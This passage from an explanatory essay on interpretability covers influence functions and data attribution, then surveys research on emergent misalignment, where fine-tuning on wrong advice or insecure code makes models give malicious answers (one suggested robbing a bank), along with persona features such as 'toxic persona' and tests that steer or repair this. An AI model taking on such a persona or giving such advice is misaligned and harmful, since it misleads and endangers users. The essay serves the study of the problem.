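For example, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, and always predicts θ. Its loss on a number z is (θ − z)²/2, and its training numbers are 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is their average, 3, and H is 1. For a test number of 1, the influence of the 6 is (3 − 1) × 1 × (3 − 6) = −6. Dividing by the number of training examples, 3, gives an estimated drop of 2 in the test loss if the 6 is removed. Retraining without the 6 would change θ to 1.5 and lower the test loss from 2 to 0.125, a drop of 1.875.

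The estimate is good here, but H is much larger in real networks. It has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with 100 million weights has an H with 10 quadrillion entries. Researchers therefore approximate it. The crudest method ignores H and compares only gradients. A more careful one, K-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its part of H from two much smaller tables. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used approximations of this kind to make estimates for models with up to 52 billion weights.

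The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large networks. Retraining is partly random, so a network might change even if the removed example had no effect. Training examples, like neurons, can be redundant. If a network can learn the same thing from any of a hundred photographs of noodles in woks, removing one of them will change very little.

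### Tests against retraining

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, got somewhat better results from a more controlled test. They trained one model on text that included a grammatical pattern, and another after removing all the sentences they could find that contained it. One pattern involved words such as "any" and "anymore", which normally need a negative. Removing those sentences lowered the largest model's accuracy on that pattern from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

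The researchers then took test questions that only the full model got right and checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences came from the removed set. For the largest model, the best method reached 86% on one pattern but only 30% on reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". A keyword search found the reflexives every time, though it did worse on most of the other tests. Many of the influential sentences from outside the removed set were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to produce "hurt himself".

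Influence functions did worse on facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the most influential sentences mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Their experiment also shows that the results of removing data can be hard to interpret. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts they tested. When they trained another model on Wikipedia without the sentences that linked the two names, it failed on only 261 of them. It may have guessed some of the others from related facts, and the filter probably missed some sentences. If a mistake persists after the suspected data is removed, that data may still have contributed to it.

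Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate how training examples influence a single part of a network. They replace the loss on z′ with a measure f of what that part does:

influence on the part = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

They use only the part's weights. This is close to the tool that Olah and his co-authors suggested in 2018 for tracing a floppy-ear detector to its training images.

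The main tests concerned induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. After "A B" and then another "A", they make "B" more likely. When Chen and colleagues repeated part of the training of four small Pythia models but ignored the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating the same samples made the heads form sooner, while ignoring or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. The influential samples were very repetitive and included a lot of XML and LaTeX.

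That is good evidence that the method found influential text. But the heads ended up about equally strong whether the researchers removed or duplicated it, and they still grew noticeably when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples. The influential samples mostly affected how fast the heads formed. If a harmful detector developed in the same way, deleting the worst examples would only delay it. Chen and colleagues report preliminary examples for learned features, but their retraining experiments were on attention heads, so using the method to link training images to a single neuron is still largely untested.

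### Bad advice and villains

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning (further training) on a small set of examples of code with security flaws, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the best-known attempt to connect misbehaviour, internal features and training data.

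They first varied the training data. For each of eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model misbehave on a set of 44 unrelated prompts, but training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank. Because only the answers differed, we can be fairly confident that the wrong ones caused the misbehaviour.

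Wang and colleagues then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million learned features. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most and steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of the feature's pattern to the activations. They kept the ten that affected misbehaviour most. Adding these features made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

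The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, judging by the texts that activated it most, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several other features responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with those characters' other habits.

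The active features also varied with the fine-tuning data. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. In another experiment, the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active at 5% bad data.

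Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning. This might work well, but a model trained on 5% bad data scored zero for misbehaviour, so a warning about that model could also be a false alarm. As with Nanda's measures, researchers chose the feature after seeing the fault. Wang and colleagues did find that activations on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts, ranked it and three sarcasm features among the top 100, but someone would still have had to recognise which of the hundred mattered.

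The misalignment was surprisingly easy to repair. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each left only 0.1% of its answers misaligned. (That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Training it on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but the resulting model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. Neither repair required knowledge of the features, so their success does not confirm the explanation in terms of characters.

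Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could produce it at will and had a copy of the model from just before it started. The fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to stand out.

### Replications and doubts

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the feature analysis on four smaller models that anyone can download. They again found features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation that became more active after training on bad advice. Of the 126 features they tested, 25 caused misbehaviour when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest feature caused misbehaviour in 62% of answers, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Because strong steering of any kind can disrupt a model, they also tested random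 features from the same lists, which had almost no effect.

In the replication, the features whose activation had risen most were not the most effective for steering, and some features that could cause misbehaviour could not reliably suppress it. The standard test has only a few questions and uses another language model to judge the answers. Vetter and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised the test as unrealistic.

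In their most useful experiment, they investigated where the features come from by searching a million web documents for those that activated each harmful feature most. Many were about villains, domination and abuse. If the model had learned its bad characters from such documents, training on more of them might bring those characters out. To test this, they trained the corresponding model on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 features. The feature became more active in 21 cases, but the models did not become coherently misaligned. Training on raw web text often just made them produce more web text, and cleaned-up versions in question-and-answer form did no better.

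The result changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents. After training on these, the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time. The rate was 4.0% after training on questions and answers based on random documents, so the subject matter contributed, but so did the form or the style of machine-written text. The experiment cannot separate the effects of form and style.

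Another objection is that a feature found by comparing a model before and after it went wrong may only describe the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore identifies its persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, and compares each intervention with a random one of the same size. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) recommends measuring internal changes throughout harmful fine-tuning and comparing them with those in a model given harmless training. This would combine checkpoints with a control, which the studies of persona features have mostly lacked.

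### Which links come from looking inside

The persona explanation is a chain of claims that rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the fine-tuning data caused the misbehaviour | Training on correct and wrong answers to the same questions | Changed data |
| Certain features help to produce it | Comparing activations, then steering | Inspection and intervention |
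| Those features stand for kinds of character | Reading the texts that activate them most | Inspection |
| Texts about such characters created the features | Similar texts activate them | Untested |
| Correct answers undo the misbehaviour | Further training | Changed data |

The first and last claims do not depend on looking inside the model. The link between them came from inspecting it, and explains why bad advice about cars should lead to advice about robbing banks. Data experiments alone would not easily have suggested that explanation. However, none of this evidence concerns single neurons. Of the studies described here, only the one on modular addition interpreted individual neurons in detail, and even in that study the best evidence about weight decay came from training without weight decay.

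Inspection can also show which data to examine, as it did with Claude's badly translated training examples. The search is harder for persona features, because the suspected texts are scattered through an enormous body of writing that the models' developers do not publish.

The fourth claim could still be tested on a smaller scale. One could train two models from scratch, one of them without stories about villains and manipulators, and then fine-tune both on the same bad advice. If those stories are the source of the features, the model trained without them should have weaker features or none, and its misbehaviour should spread less. The test would also need a third model, trained without the same amount of other fiction, to check that the effect doesn't come from removing fiction in general. All three models would need checkpoints, in case leaving out the villains only makes the features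 form later, as happened with the induction heads. Vetter and colleagues did not have the computing power for this kind of test.
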